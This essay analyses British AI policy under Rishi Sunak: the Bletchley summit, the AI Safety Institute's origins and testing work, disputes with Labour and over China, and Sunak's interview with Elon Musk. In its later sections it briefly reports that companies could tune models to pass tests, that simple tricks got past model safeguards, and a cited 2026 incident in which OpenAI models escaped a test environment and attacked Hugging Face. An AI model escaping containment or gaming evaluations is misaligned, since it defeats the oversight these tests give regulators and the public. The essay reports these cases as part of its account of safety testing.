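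Public warnings about AI were also increasing. Around the time of the white paper, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak later chose to run his taskforce. In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the white paper's approach "toothless exhortation". In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely about the risks, and then signed the statement on extinction. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as in "a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit that June.

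Critics gave a different explanation, which was that a small network had the prime minister's ear. Many of them pointed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Laurie Clarke's article for Politico in September 2023, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, put the theory in its headline. The fullest list of names came from The Citizens, a campaigning group of journalists, in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023):

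- Paul Christiano, a taskforce adviser, had worked at OpenAI. He was also advising Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies.
- Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million from investors who included two founders of DeepMind.
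- Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had taken several million dollars from Google.

DSIT did not respond to The Citizens' questions about conflicts of interest, which was not reassuring. But the list shows who had links to whom, not that these people changed Sunak's mind. The timing makes that unlikely for most of them, because he announced the summit before he put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce and gave it a new focus on safety. The choice of these advisers looks more like a result of his change of mind than its cause. Clifford and Bengio also had links with technology companies, whose aims differ from those of effective altruists.

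The Citizens suggested that large companies liked talk of AI doom because it distracted people from present harms and because heavy rules would keep out smaller rivals. The first reason is plausible, but the second fits badly with what Sunak did, since he announced no heavy rules.

Sunak's meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom signed the statement on extinction, is stronger evidence of influence. Ritchie and colleagues, citing later reporting, say the three discussed how severe the danger was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a London summit in 2018, but it matters that the people who pressed the idea on Sunak in 2023 ran the companies he wanted to attract and to test.

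Both explanations are probably partly right. ChatGPT and the public warnings explain the timing, and they would have reached any prime minister. The people around Sunak help explain why he focused on frontier models rather than, say, the software that employers were already using to sort job applications. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that fears about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) often "eclipsed" the harms that companies were already causing. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer whose comments the University of Oxford (2023) published on the day of the speech, doubted that anyone could learn much from "thinking about long-term risks without any supporting data".

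Tarassenko had a point about the evidence, since Clifford's argument was a forecast from spending and he told MPs that the risk from existing models was "relatively low". But Gill thought Covid had shown why governments should attend to unlikely disasters before they happen. The programme at Bletchley was also less narrow than critics had feared. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* found a good deal of room for discussion, and Clifford told the committee that he counted bias as a safety risk and rejected the division between short-term and long-term dangers.

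### The dividing line with Labour

At the Royal Society, Sunak called his refusal to rush into regulation "a point of principle". He said his government believed in innovation and would always have "a presumption to encourage it, not stifle it". This gave him a dividing line, the Westminster term for an issue a party picks to set itself apart from its rival.

Labour took some time to define its own position. At London Tech Week in June 2023, its leader, Keir Starmer, worried more about fairness than catastrophe. He said AI might widen inequality and leave some places poorer, and called for "Labour values, of working in partnership with business". At the Labour conference in October, the party's technology team attacked "tech bro" Sunak for slow progress and the wrong priorities, as UKTN's *Labour slams 'tech bro' Sunak's approach to AI* (2023) reported. A New Statesman article noted that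 the party had still not set out a full position on regulation, including whether it wanted an independent regulator.

Peter Kyle, then the shadow technology secretary, announced a firmer policy on the morning of 2 November, the day Sunak was to host world leaders. A Labour government would "urgently" introduce binding rules for companies that built the most powerful models. According to Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023), companies would have to report before they trained models above a certain level of capability, carry out safety tests under independent oversight, and keep their information secure. Labour included the promise of binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto.

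Kyle presented the policy with an insult that Starmer had already used. He said it was "not good enough for our 'inaction man' Prime Minister" to tell the public about risks that "could end our way of life" and then refuse to hurry. Kyle left out that Sunak had described the extreme risks as unlikely. He added that the United States and the EU had left Sunak behind. The comparison with the United States had more substance, because on 30 October President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of models more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

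A separate New Statesman article on 2 November compared Sunak's wait-and-see approach to the failures to regulate social media in the 2010s and reckless banks in the 2000s. Its author preferred Labour's position but called the details "obscure", and doubted that AI would matter much to voters who could no longer pay their bills.

The King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's plans for the coming year, included no AI bill. Two days later Michelle Donelan reported to MPs on the summit, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She called the summit "a turning point in our history" and said AI was not a subject for "party political squabbling or point scoring". Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, welcomed the agreements and supported the AI Safety Institute, but pointed out that the government planned a bill on pedicabs in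 London and none on frontier AI. He said it confused the public to hear a prime minister warn of the dangers of AI and then say he was in no rush.

Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the science committee, made the same complaint. He congratulated the government on getting the United States, the EU and China to agree a text, but reminded Donelan that the white paper had promised a more modest law, which would have made existing regulators have "due regard" to its principles, and that this too was missing. He asked her to use the "final opportunity before a general election", warning that other countries would otherwise set the rules. Luke Evans, who had passed on Sunak's message to his constituents two weeks earlier, agreed with Clark that much of the technology was already in use.

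Among the smaller parties, the Scottish National Party objected that ministers had kept the Scottish and Welsh governments out of the summit, and Donelan answered that AI was not a devolved matter. The Liberal Democrat Jamie Stone welcomed the Declaration and asked for cross-party talks on future laws, which she agreed to. The debate gave party leaders little to use in an election campaign.

### Were the warnings and the lack of a law coherent?

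Sunak's practical defence was that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. This is a good argument against calls for detailed technical standards in 2023. The EU's negotiators proposed stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Only a handful of models had passed that mark, and experts were already debating how to stop such definitions going out of date.

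The argument that a government must understand AI models before regulating them is much less convincing as a reply to Labour's proposals. Requiring developers to report training runs, or to let independent testers see the results, would help a government gain that understanding. Sunak said that developers should not be "marking their own homework". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said he seemed "content to continue to allow this to happen anyway". That was a little unfair, since Sunak was building an institute to do its own tests, but the institute could test only what companies agreed to show it.

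Rodda asked what would happen if a new company built a powerful model and never joined the scheme, or if an existing member left. Donelan replied that Britain already had several regulators and called the testing agreement "monumental", but she did not say what would happen in either case. Because the scheme was voluntary, ministers could have done little except complain.

Donelan's stronger argument was that a bill would take about a year to pass, while the next generation of models would arrive within six months, so an immediate agreement would be more useful than a later law. That explains why the government sought an agreement first, but not why it couldn't start on a bill as well. With an election due, a bill left out of that year's King's Speech would probably have to wait for the next government.

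In Sunak's defence, he said the worst dangers were unlikely, and if Clifford was right, they lay mostly in models that did not exist yet. Gill also approved of his wish to understand the facts "before jumping to solutions", and thought it would leave Britain agile while the technology moved fast. On this view, it was sensible to train the inspectors before writing the rules. The policy made sense as a short delay, but Sunak never told voters what would end it, and calling it a principle made it sound permanent.

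The slogan didn't help Sunak on AI. He had no objection to long-term legislation in general, since he planned a law to raise the smoking age every year, which was meant to protect children long after he left office. On AI, he instead asked voters to trust his judgement, and he was in a weak position to do so because he was some 18 points behind in the polls.

In February 2024 the government moved closer to its critics, predicting in its response to the white paper consultation that all countries would "in time" want "targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable systems. Kyle used this against Donelan the same month, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). He said that her own paper accepted the need for mandatory reporting and that the United States and the EU had "already done it", and asked whether she was waiting for a Labour government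 to keep the country safe. He overstated both points, since the paper was vaguer than that and the EU did not pass its act until March. When another MP asked a similar question a few weeks before the Seoul summit, Donelan dismissed it as "absolute tosh" and repeated that the government would "not rush to legislate", according to Parallel Parliament.

By then the parties disagreed mainly about timing. Both expected binding rules for the most powerful models, supported the AI Safety Institute, and said they wanted innovation. Sunak had presented the difference as a matter of principle, which helped him with investors, while Labour had said it was about courage.

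### The Conservative quarrel over China

The row over China's invitation was louder and mostly took place inside Sunak's party. Relations with Beijing were already poor, and the police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* reported that the government had gone ahead with the invitation because of China's strength in technology. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that many people, including Conservatives, had criticised the decision.

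The most prominent critic of the invitation to China was Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor. She wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to cancel it, Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China to attend flagship* on the day of the Royal Society speech. Truss argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control", and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. In 2020 Oliver Dowden, by then Sunak's deputy, had ordered the removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G phone networks, and Truss thought the same concerns should have ruled out inviting China.

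Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had also pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, called the invitation to China "broadly good news". He accepted that China might watch what others did and then go its own way, but he did not want to exclude it before talks began.

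Sunak addressed China's invitation openly in the speech rather than playing it down. "And yes – we've invited China," he said, before acknowledging that some people wanted to exclude it. He concluded that the invitation might not have been easy, but it was right. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* presents the invitation as a chance for him to play "the mature statesman", but also as a risk because hawks could exploit it.

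Inviting China was Sunak's best example of doing the right thing and not the easy thing. Few people in Britain opposed making AI safer, so he risked little by calling for it, and AI companies had no reason to object when he declined to regulate them. The invitation, however, led to a public argument with a former prime minister and a former leader of his party. He also risked China not coming. Forrest and Devlin quoted him as unable to say "with 100 per cent certainty" that China would attend, and Dowden said ministers would wait and see who turned up.

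China attended and signed the Declaration. In his closing statement, Sunak recalled that some had said Britain should not invite China and others that it would never get an agreement, and added, "Both were wrong." Donelan went further in the Commons, telling MPs that doubters had said China would not come, then that it would not sign, then that it would not go on collaborating, but that each time it had. An unnamed No 10 insider told the New Statesman that getting the United States, the EU and China in a room together was "incredible". Gill thought Sunak had got through the controversy, with some help from Musk, who called Chinese involvement "essential".

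Those who had predicted that China would refuse to sign the Declaration were wrong, but its signature did not resolve Truss's complaint that China would sign and then ignore the agreement. The Declaration was non-binding, so there was little in it for China to break.

The China hawks had also got more of what they wanted than the argument suggested. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the second day had two tracks. China's minister joined Donelan's, where governments agreed on the State of the Science report. Sunak's track, on testing models with the companies, was only for "like-minded" countries. Clifford said this was planned from early on and did not result from a disagreement. He said Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and Britain lacked the security ties with China that such intrusive testing required.

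Sunak could therefore tell voters that he had stood up to his critics, while keeping China away from the part of the summit that touched on national security. Donelan's claim about continued collaboration was premature. China did not sign the Seoul summit's declaration the following May, though it signed the next one, in Paris in 2025.

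## What was new in the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute?

The AI Safety Institute was the only result Sunak announced at Bletchley that had its own staff and budget, but little of it was new by then. Between April and November 2023, his government made five announcements about what was really one body, under three names and with the same £100 million. Its purpose shifted and its staff grew during those months, but the biggest change was the last, when ministers made it permanent.

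### One body, five announcements

Ministers first mentioned a taskforce in March 2023, in an update to Britain's foreign and defence strategy. On 24 April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for AI models and on AI for public services, and promised the first pilots within six months. They wanted "sovereign" AI that Britain could control, and they wanted businesses to adopt AI widely. They valued safety mainly because people would not use systems they distrusted, although Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop.

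This was new money, and none of the four later announcements put a figure on any more of it for the taskforce.

On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised him "delegated authority", which let him make decisions quickly inside government but gave him no power over AI companies. They also changed the taskforce's direction, making safety research "a key focus" in the run-up to the summit that Sunak had announced eleven days earlier.

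The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth explained the new name by pointing to the risk that more capable models would increase threats from hackers and biological weapons. The report's main news was about recruitment. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth's team had more than 50 years of collective experience in the field, and on 30 October Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years.

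Adding up years of experience can make a team look stronger than it is, since a few senior recruits may account for decades of the total. But Hogarth had hired people from DeepMind and Microsoft when companies were competing hard for them. He had also recruited Ollie Ilott, who ran the prime minister's domestic private office, as the taskforce's director. Sunak gave up a senior aide about a year before an election, which suggests he wanted the project to work.

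Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government", but it remained an ordinary part of DSIT, under the usual Treasury controls. It also kept some of its original job. Donelan's statement to MPs on 19 September, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023), still listed AI for the public sector among the taskforce's tasks, alongside safety.

When Sunak promised an institute on 26 October, he added no money, staff or powers. He presented the taskforce as something already done and the institute as a way to "go even further". He did not mention that the institute would replace the taskforce, so a listener could easily have thought they were separate bodies. The government was more open in its launch release on 2 November, explaining that the institute put the taskforce "on a permanent footing". Hogarth stayed as chair, and the researchers and advisory board moved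 with him.

The institute's remit was in one respect narrower than the taskforce's. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that DSIT kept the work on public services and on strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. That work had made up most of the original plan for the taskforce in April.

In the UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers also promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. Its researchers would get priority access to the government's new AI computers. They would examine whether a model could help criminals or terrorists, whether it might harm society through bias or manipulation, how easily users could break its safeguards, and whether humans could lose control of it.

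The institute got no legal powers. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that it was "not a regulator itself". The institute would not declare any model safe, and companies would still decide what to release.

### The claims about money and being first

Sunak told his Royal Society audience that the £100 million was "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The amount was right, but describing it all as safety funding was generous. In April ministers had meant much of the money for infrastructure and public services, and they did not say in any of the five announcements how much was for safety.

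Even so, the boast was probably true. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the institute's budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart. Even if only half of the £100 million had gone to safety, Britain would still have been well ahead. Leading was easier than it sounds, because few other governments were spending on AI safety in 2023.

Ministers made the "world's first" claim twice for the same people. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government called the taskforce "the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI" and then called the institute the first state-backed organisation of its kind. If the taskforce was first, the institute was a continuation of it. But Britain had a team at work months before anyone else, and others copied the idea. By late 2024, the AI Security Institute counted ten equivalent bodies in an international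 network. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa, a critic of later British policy, credits the country with inventing a new kind of institution.

### Did the Americans upstage Sunak?

On 1 November, six days after Sunak's speech, Kamala Harris announced the first copy of the British institute, an American AI safety institute, in a speech at the US embassy in London. The National's *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI in the public interest* (2023) described the announcement as "imitating" Sunak. The same day, Raimondo told delegates at Bletchley that the American institute would be part of NIST, the US government's standards agency, and promised a formal partnership with the British one (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023).

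In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Anand Menon, director of the research group UK in a Changing Europe, said the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit" and called their timing insensitive, because Sunak was trying to show that Britain led the field. Harris had spoken away from Bletchley to get more press attention, and her team was pleased with the result. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before her speech, also distracted from the summit. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Nover in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* that Sunak needed the summit "to project success at home".

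British and American officials denied any tension. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had shared its plans months earlier and that the two governments had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. If so, Sunak's officials knew that an American institute was coming when he promised the world's first. That doesn't make his claim false, but it makes it look more like an effort to announce first. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development" at his closing press conference.

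Sunak had reason to welcome the American institute, even if it drew press attention away from him. The two governments signed an agreement in April 2024, and their institutes later tested models together. The Americans also did not keep the lead for long. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its title.

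### What the companies agreed to

Sunak's third boast was that AI companies, "uniquely in the world", had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". No other country had such a deal. It went back to his meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME, he surprised them by turning the conversation from economic opportunities to risks, and got each to agree to let his taskforce test new models before release.

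Officials had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" with the companies but not the technical details, which they were still debating after Sunak announced the deal on 12 June.

Officials first asked the companies for the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. With these, the taskforce could have examined the inside of a model as well as its answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have invited requests from others. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

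Another problem was that the tests would run on the companies' own computers, where a company could watch them and might adjust its model to pass. Under the eventual compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the testers ask it about a harmless virus. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed help with a harmless virus could do the same with a dangerous one.

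When Sunak made his boast in October, he had a real promise from the companies, but his officials had found it hard to turn into a working arrangement. The government was more careful in the new institute's founding paper than Sunak was in his speech, writing that it "will seek" access for the institute.

The agreement of 2 November extended beyond OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Inflection and Musk's xAI also backing it. Sunak called it a "landmark agreement", and the UK government described it to the press as "ground-breaking".

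The text is much looser. In the version the UK government published, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments would plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". No company promised to hand over a model by a certain date, to publish the results, or to hold back a model that did badly. Governments were also expected to make sure that outsiders tested the models developed in their own countries, which for most of the leading models meant the United States. Britain could test those models as a partner, but had no right to do so.

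The results were better than the wording suggested. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But each test depended on the company's cooperation. The same magazine later reported that Google had not given the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before releasing it in March 2025, although Google said it had shared the model with the institute.

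### Who checked the advisers?

The Citizens, the campaigning journalists who had listed the advisers' links with AI companies and effective altruist funders, also asked how the government was managing those links. The government had clearly answered this for Hogarth in June, when it announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and that it would review his position as the work developed.

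For everyone else, the UK government promised only that DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the usual rules on jobs after leaving government would apply. DSIT left questions unanswered, including what this meant in practice and whether Paul Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

The most awkward case was in Hogarth's own progress report. He introduced Christiano as an adviser and as co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and a few paragraphs later announced a partnership with ARC Evals, the centre's model-testing team. Byline Times added that Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI, was now advising the centre.

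The choice can reasonably be defended. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, which few organisations had done. A taskforce that avoided everyone with ties to the industry would have struggled to hire anyone who understood it. The Citizens did not show that any adviser had steered money or findings towards friends. But the department could have answered most of the criticism by publishing what its advisers had declared, and it chose not to respond.

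A more lasting conflict came from the institute's dependence on the companies. In the founding paper, ministers thanked companies for offering to lend staff to the body that would test their models. Irving admitted that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the laboratories, and said this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The government also wants these companies to invest in Britain, which gives ministers another reason to avoid antagonising them.

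### Surviving a change of government

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, whereas Hogarth had found one in DSIT a year earlier. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he announced an office in San Francisco and published the institute's first test results, which showed that even basic tricks could get round the safeguards of the models tested. The institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and businesses and other governments adopted it.

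Two months later Sunak was out of office. His promise to fund the institute until 2030 did not bind Labour, which spent its first weeks in government looking for Conservative commitments to cancel and found £1.3 billion of them in technology alone. Labour kept the institute, which has now worked under three prime ministers. Its survival is better evidence of substance than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, because a government can leave its predecessor's signature on a non-binding statement without spending money or effort. The institute needs salaries, computers and a minister willing to defend it every year, and a new government that saw it as Sunak's publicity exercise could have closed it quietly.

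The institute's survival is limited evidence, because governments often keep small bodies to avoid the trouble of closing them, and Labour had supported this one from the start. Labour also changed the institute from the version Sunak had set up.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could help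 the economy grow.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", Government Technology reported in *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. Hogarth made a similar defence, saying that the focus "from the start has been on security" (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

He was partly right, since three of the taskforce's first seven advisers worked in national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the government also said the institute would no longer work on freedom of speech or bias, which had been in its founding remit. Sunak had promised voters at the Royal Society that it would cover "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research body, warned that a whole range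 of harms could go unaddressed, and said it was unclear whether anyone in government still planned to deal with them.

Meyer saw the change as part of an effort to fall in line with the Trump administration. That week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul. Rachovitsa reads it the same way and notes that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience" in its public material. The timing makes this explanation plausible, although Kyle's stated reasons also fit work the institute was already doing. Either way, Labour kept the part of Sunak's institute that dealt with catastrophes and crime and dropped part of what he had offered people worried about everyday harms.

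### The institute as a tester in 2026

The institute's reputation has grown since the renaming. When Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States that it allowed to assess the model, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank. Within a week the institute had published a warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure. The article's author held a CEPA fellowship under a Google programme, and the institute tests Google's models, so she was not a wholly detached judge.

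Her evidence is still fairly strong. The institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, about twice as many as at the start of 2025. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute's testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before the release. These fixes resolve, for at least one model, a doubt that TIME raised in January 2025, when the institute had not yet proved that its tests made AI systems safer.

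The institute has also kept publishing worrying results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. The institute concluded that recent gains in hacking skill were not limited to a single family of models, and referred to its earlier evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

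The institute still has the same formal powers as when Sunak launched it. It cannot block a release, require a company to submit a model, or make anyone fix the problems it finds. Labour's promised law on the most powerful models would have to supply those powers. The institute often keeps its results private for security and commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot always tell whether a company acted on them. Testing models before release also does little about accidents inside the companies. CEPA cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

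The institute also cannot show that a model is safe. Irving said that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every danger, and that some of the necessary experiments were possible only inside the companies, at least with the access he had. He told TIME that if his team ever needed the weights, it would ask for them again, "more intensely"; the companies would still be free to refuse.

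## What happened when Sunak interviewed Elon Musk?

A few hours after he closed the Bletchley summit, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, the owner of Tesla, SpaceX and the social network X, on stage in London. Musk said the summit would go down in history and approved of the invitation to China. He also predicted that AI would make paid work unnecessary. Several commentators thought Sunak had behaved like a fan.

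### How No 10 arranged it

Sunak announced the conversation that week with a video on X in which the "10" on the Downing Street door turned into X's logo. In PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, Tania Duarte, who co-founded a charity-style group that promotes understanding of AI, said she had thought the video was a joke and objected to No 10 lending its front door to a private company.

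On the summit's first day, Sunak told the BBC he wanted Musk involved because Musk had invested in AI, developed it and warned about its risks for over a decade. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left it a few years later and started his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. He was also famous, which mattered for a summit that Biden and several other leaders had missed. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called the interview the summit's "biggest celebrity draw".

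MPs from both main parties told PoliticsHome that the government had to deal with Musk. One Conservative backbencher compared him to China, saying that the only thing worse than talking to him was not talking to him. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, suspected that ministers cared more about being seen to take part in AI policy than about working out which questions mattered to the public. He accepted, though, that they had listened to some early complaints about the summit's narrow guest list.

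The event took place at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point'* (Villegas, 2023) reports that more than 300 business leaders attended, and City AM's *X owner Elon Musk tells PM Rishi Sunak AI will eventually mean* adds that AI experts were among them. Priya Lakhani, the founder of an education technology company, introduced the two men.

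Freddy Gray's Spectator article *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi* described the evening as part of "Business Connect", a series of events Sunak had started in April to bring business leaders and investors together with ministers (UK government, *PM doubles down on driving growth with new Business Connect series*). Nobody else seems to have used that name for the Musk event, but it would explain the guest list and why business people, not journalists, got to ask questions at the end.

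The press, including the New Statesman's reporter, sat in the back rows on one side of the room and could not ask questions. X had exclusive broadcast rights, and other channels learned that they could use its footage. Villegas reported that the venue admitted no cameras, which must have meant television cameras, because an Associated Press photographer took pictures for the other news organisations. X was due to stream the full recording at 9pm, so the public first saw the interview on Musk's platform or in clips from it on the news.

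The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), a Financial Times report, put the length at 40 minutes, while ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time when* (2023) put it at 50. Perhaps only some reporters counted the audience's questions. None of the reports gave a viewing figure. X's public counter would not provide one either, because it records how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people watched the video. Most voters who noticed the conversation probably did so through headlines and short clips.

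### Regulation and China

A partial transcript that the American magazine Skeptic published in June 2024 shows that Sunak began by quoting Bill Gates's remark that nobody of their time had done more than Musk to push the bounds of science and innovation. He then asked why Musk had spent years urging caution on AI. Musk said he had seen each version of OpenAI's language models arrive and had extrapolated from their progress. He thanked Sunak for the summit and called it "really quite profound".

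Sunak described his job as protecting the country and said that, "ideally", governments should test models before release. His wording was more accurate than some of the press coverage. The Irish News (2023) reported that technology firms had agreed not to release models until testers had checked their safety, but none of the firms had promised this.

Musk said he disagreed with less than 1% of the regulations he dealt with in his businesses. He admitted that rules on AI would be "annoying", but said that every sport has a referee and that government should play that part where public safety was at risk. The Irish News and ITV News took this as support for Sunak's approach. But the comparison fitted the binding rules that Labour had promised that morning at least as well, because a referee can stop the game and send a player off, and the AI Safety Institute had no such powers.

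Musk then came closer to Sunak's position, arguing that a government that understood the technology and could warn the public would have a powerful influence even without firm rules or enforcement. "Well, hopefully we can do better than that," Sunak replied. The New Statesman doubted Musk's sincerity on the subject, pointing out that less than a month earlier he had complained that civilisation was being strangled "one regulation at a time".

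Sunak raised the invitation to China himself, saying it had not been an easy decision and that many people had criticised him for it. Musk called China's presence "essential". He said the objection to AI safety rules he heard most often was that China would ignore them and take the lead, so a summit without China would be pointless. He thanked Sunak for inviting the Chinese. Seal (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*, that Musk also thought everyone should thank China for coming.

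This was Musk's most useful remark for Sunak, who had been arguing with his party's China hawks for weeks. Sunak also raised Liz Truss's worry, asking Musk, "Can we trust them?" Musk replied only that China's leaders had taken AI safety seriously when he discussed it with them earlier that year.

Musk also helped with the pitch to investors. He named the San Francisco Bay Area and London as the two leading centres of AI development, a more favourable assessment than the government's usual claim that Britain ranked third. Gray also heard him say that Britain was "objectively" well placed to benefit.

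### Jobs, robots and the truth

Sunak told Musk that when he talked to people about AI, they asked most often about their jobs. He offered reassurance, saying that AI was already creating jobs and worked more as a "co-pilot" than as a replacement. He added that good schools and retraining would help people keep up.

Musk was far less reassuring. He called AI the "most disruptive force in history" and said "there will come a point where no job is needed". He expected that AI would be able to do everything, though people might still work for personal satisfaction, and that they would live on a "universal high income" without shortages. He compared this to having a magic genie that granted unlimited wishes, adding that such stories usually end badly.

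Sunak's reply was the nearest he came to disagreeing with Musk. In a clip on Dailymotion, he says he believes that "work gives you meaning" and asks where people would find their drive and purpose without it. Forrest (2023), in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*, thought the exchange embarrassed the prime minister, whose party wanted him to get more Britons back into work, but Gill wrote that Sunak had let Musk's claims about work go unchallenged. Both have a point, since Sunak questioned whether a future without work would be good, but not whether it was coming. The New Statesman pointed out that he did not ask where the energy and materials for this abundance would come from.

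Musk's prediction was bad for Sunak's message to voters. A week earlier Sunak had promised them "peace of mind" about AI, and now the guest he had chosen was telling them that it would do their jobs. ITV News, City AM, Villegas, the Irish Times and TIME all put the prediction in their headlines. The TIME article, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023), also reported Sunak's objection.

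The more practical benefits that Sunak wanted to discuss got less attention. He said the government was about to add AI to its website, gov.uk, so that someone who had lost a passport five hours before a flight could ask what to do. He was also enthusiastic about giving every child a personal AI tutor. When he asked what excited Musk, Musk talked about companionship, saying that one of his sons had learning disabilities and trouble making friends, and that an AI friend would be great for him. Sunak called this "a surprising answer that's worth reflecting on".

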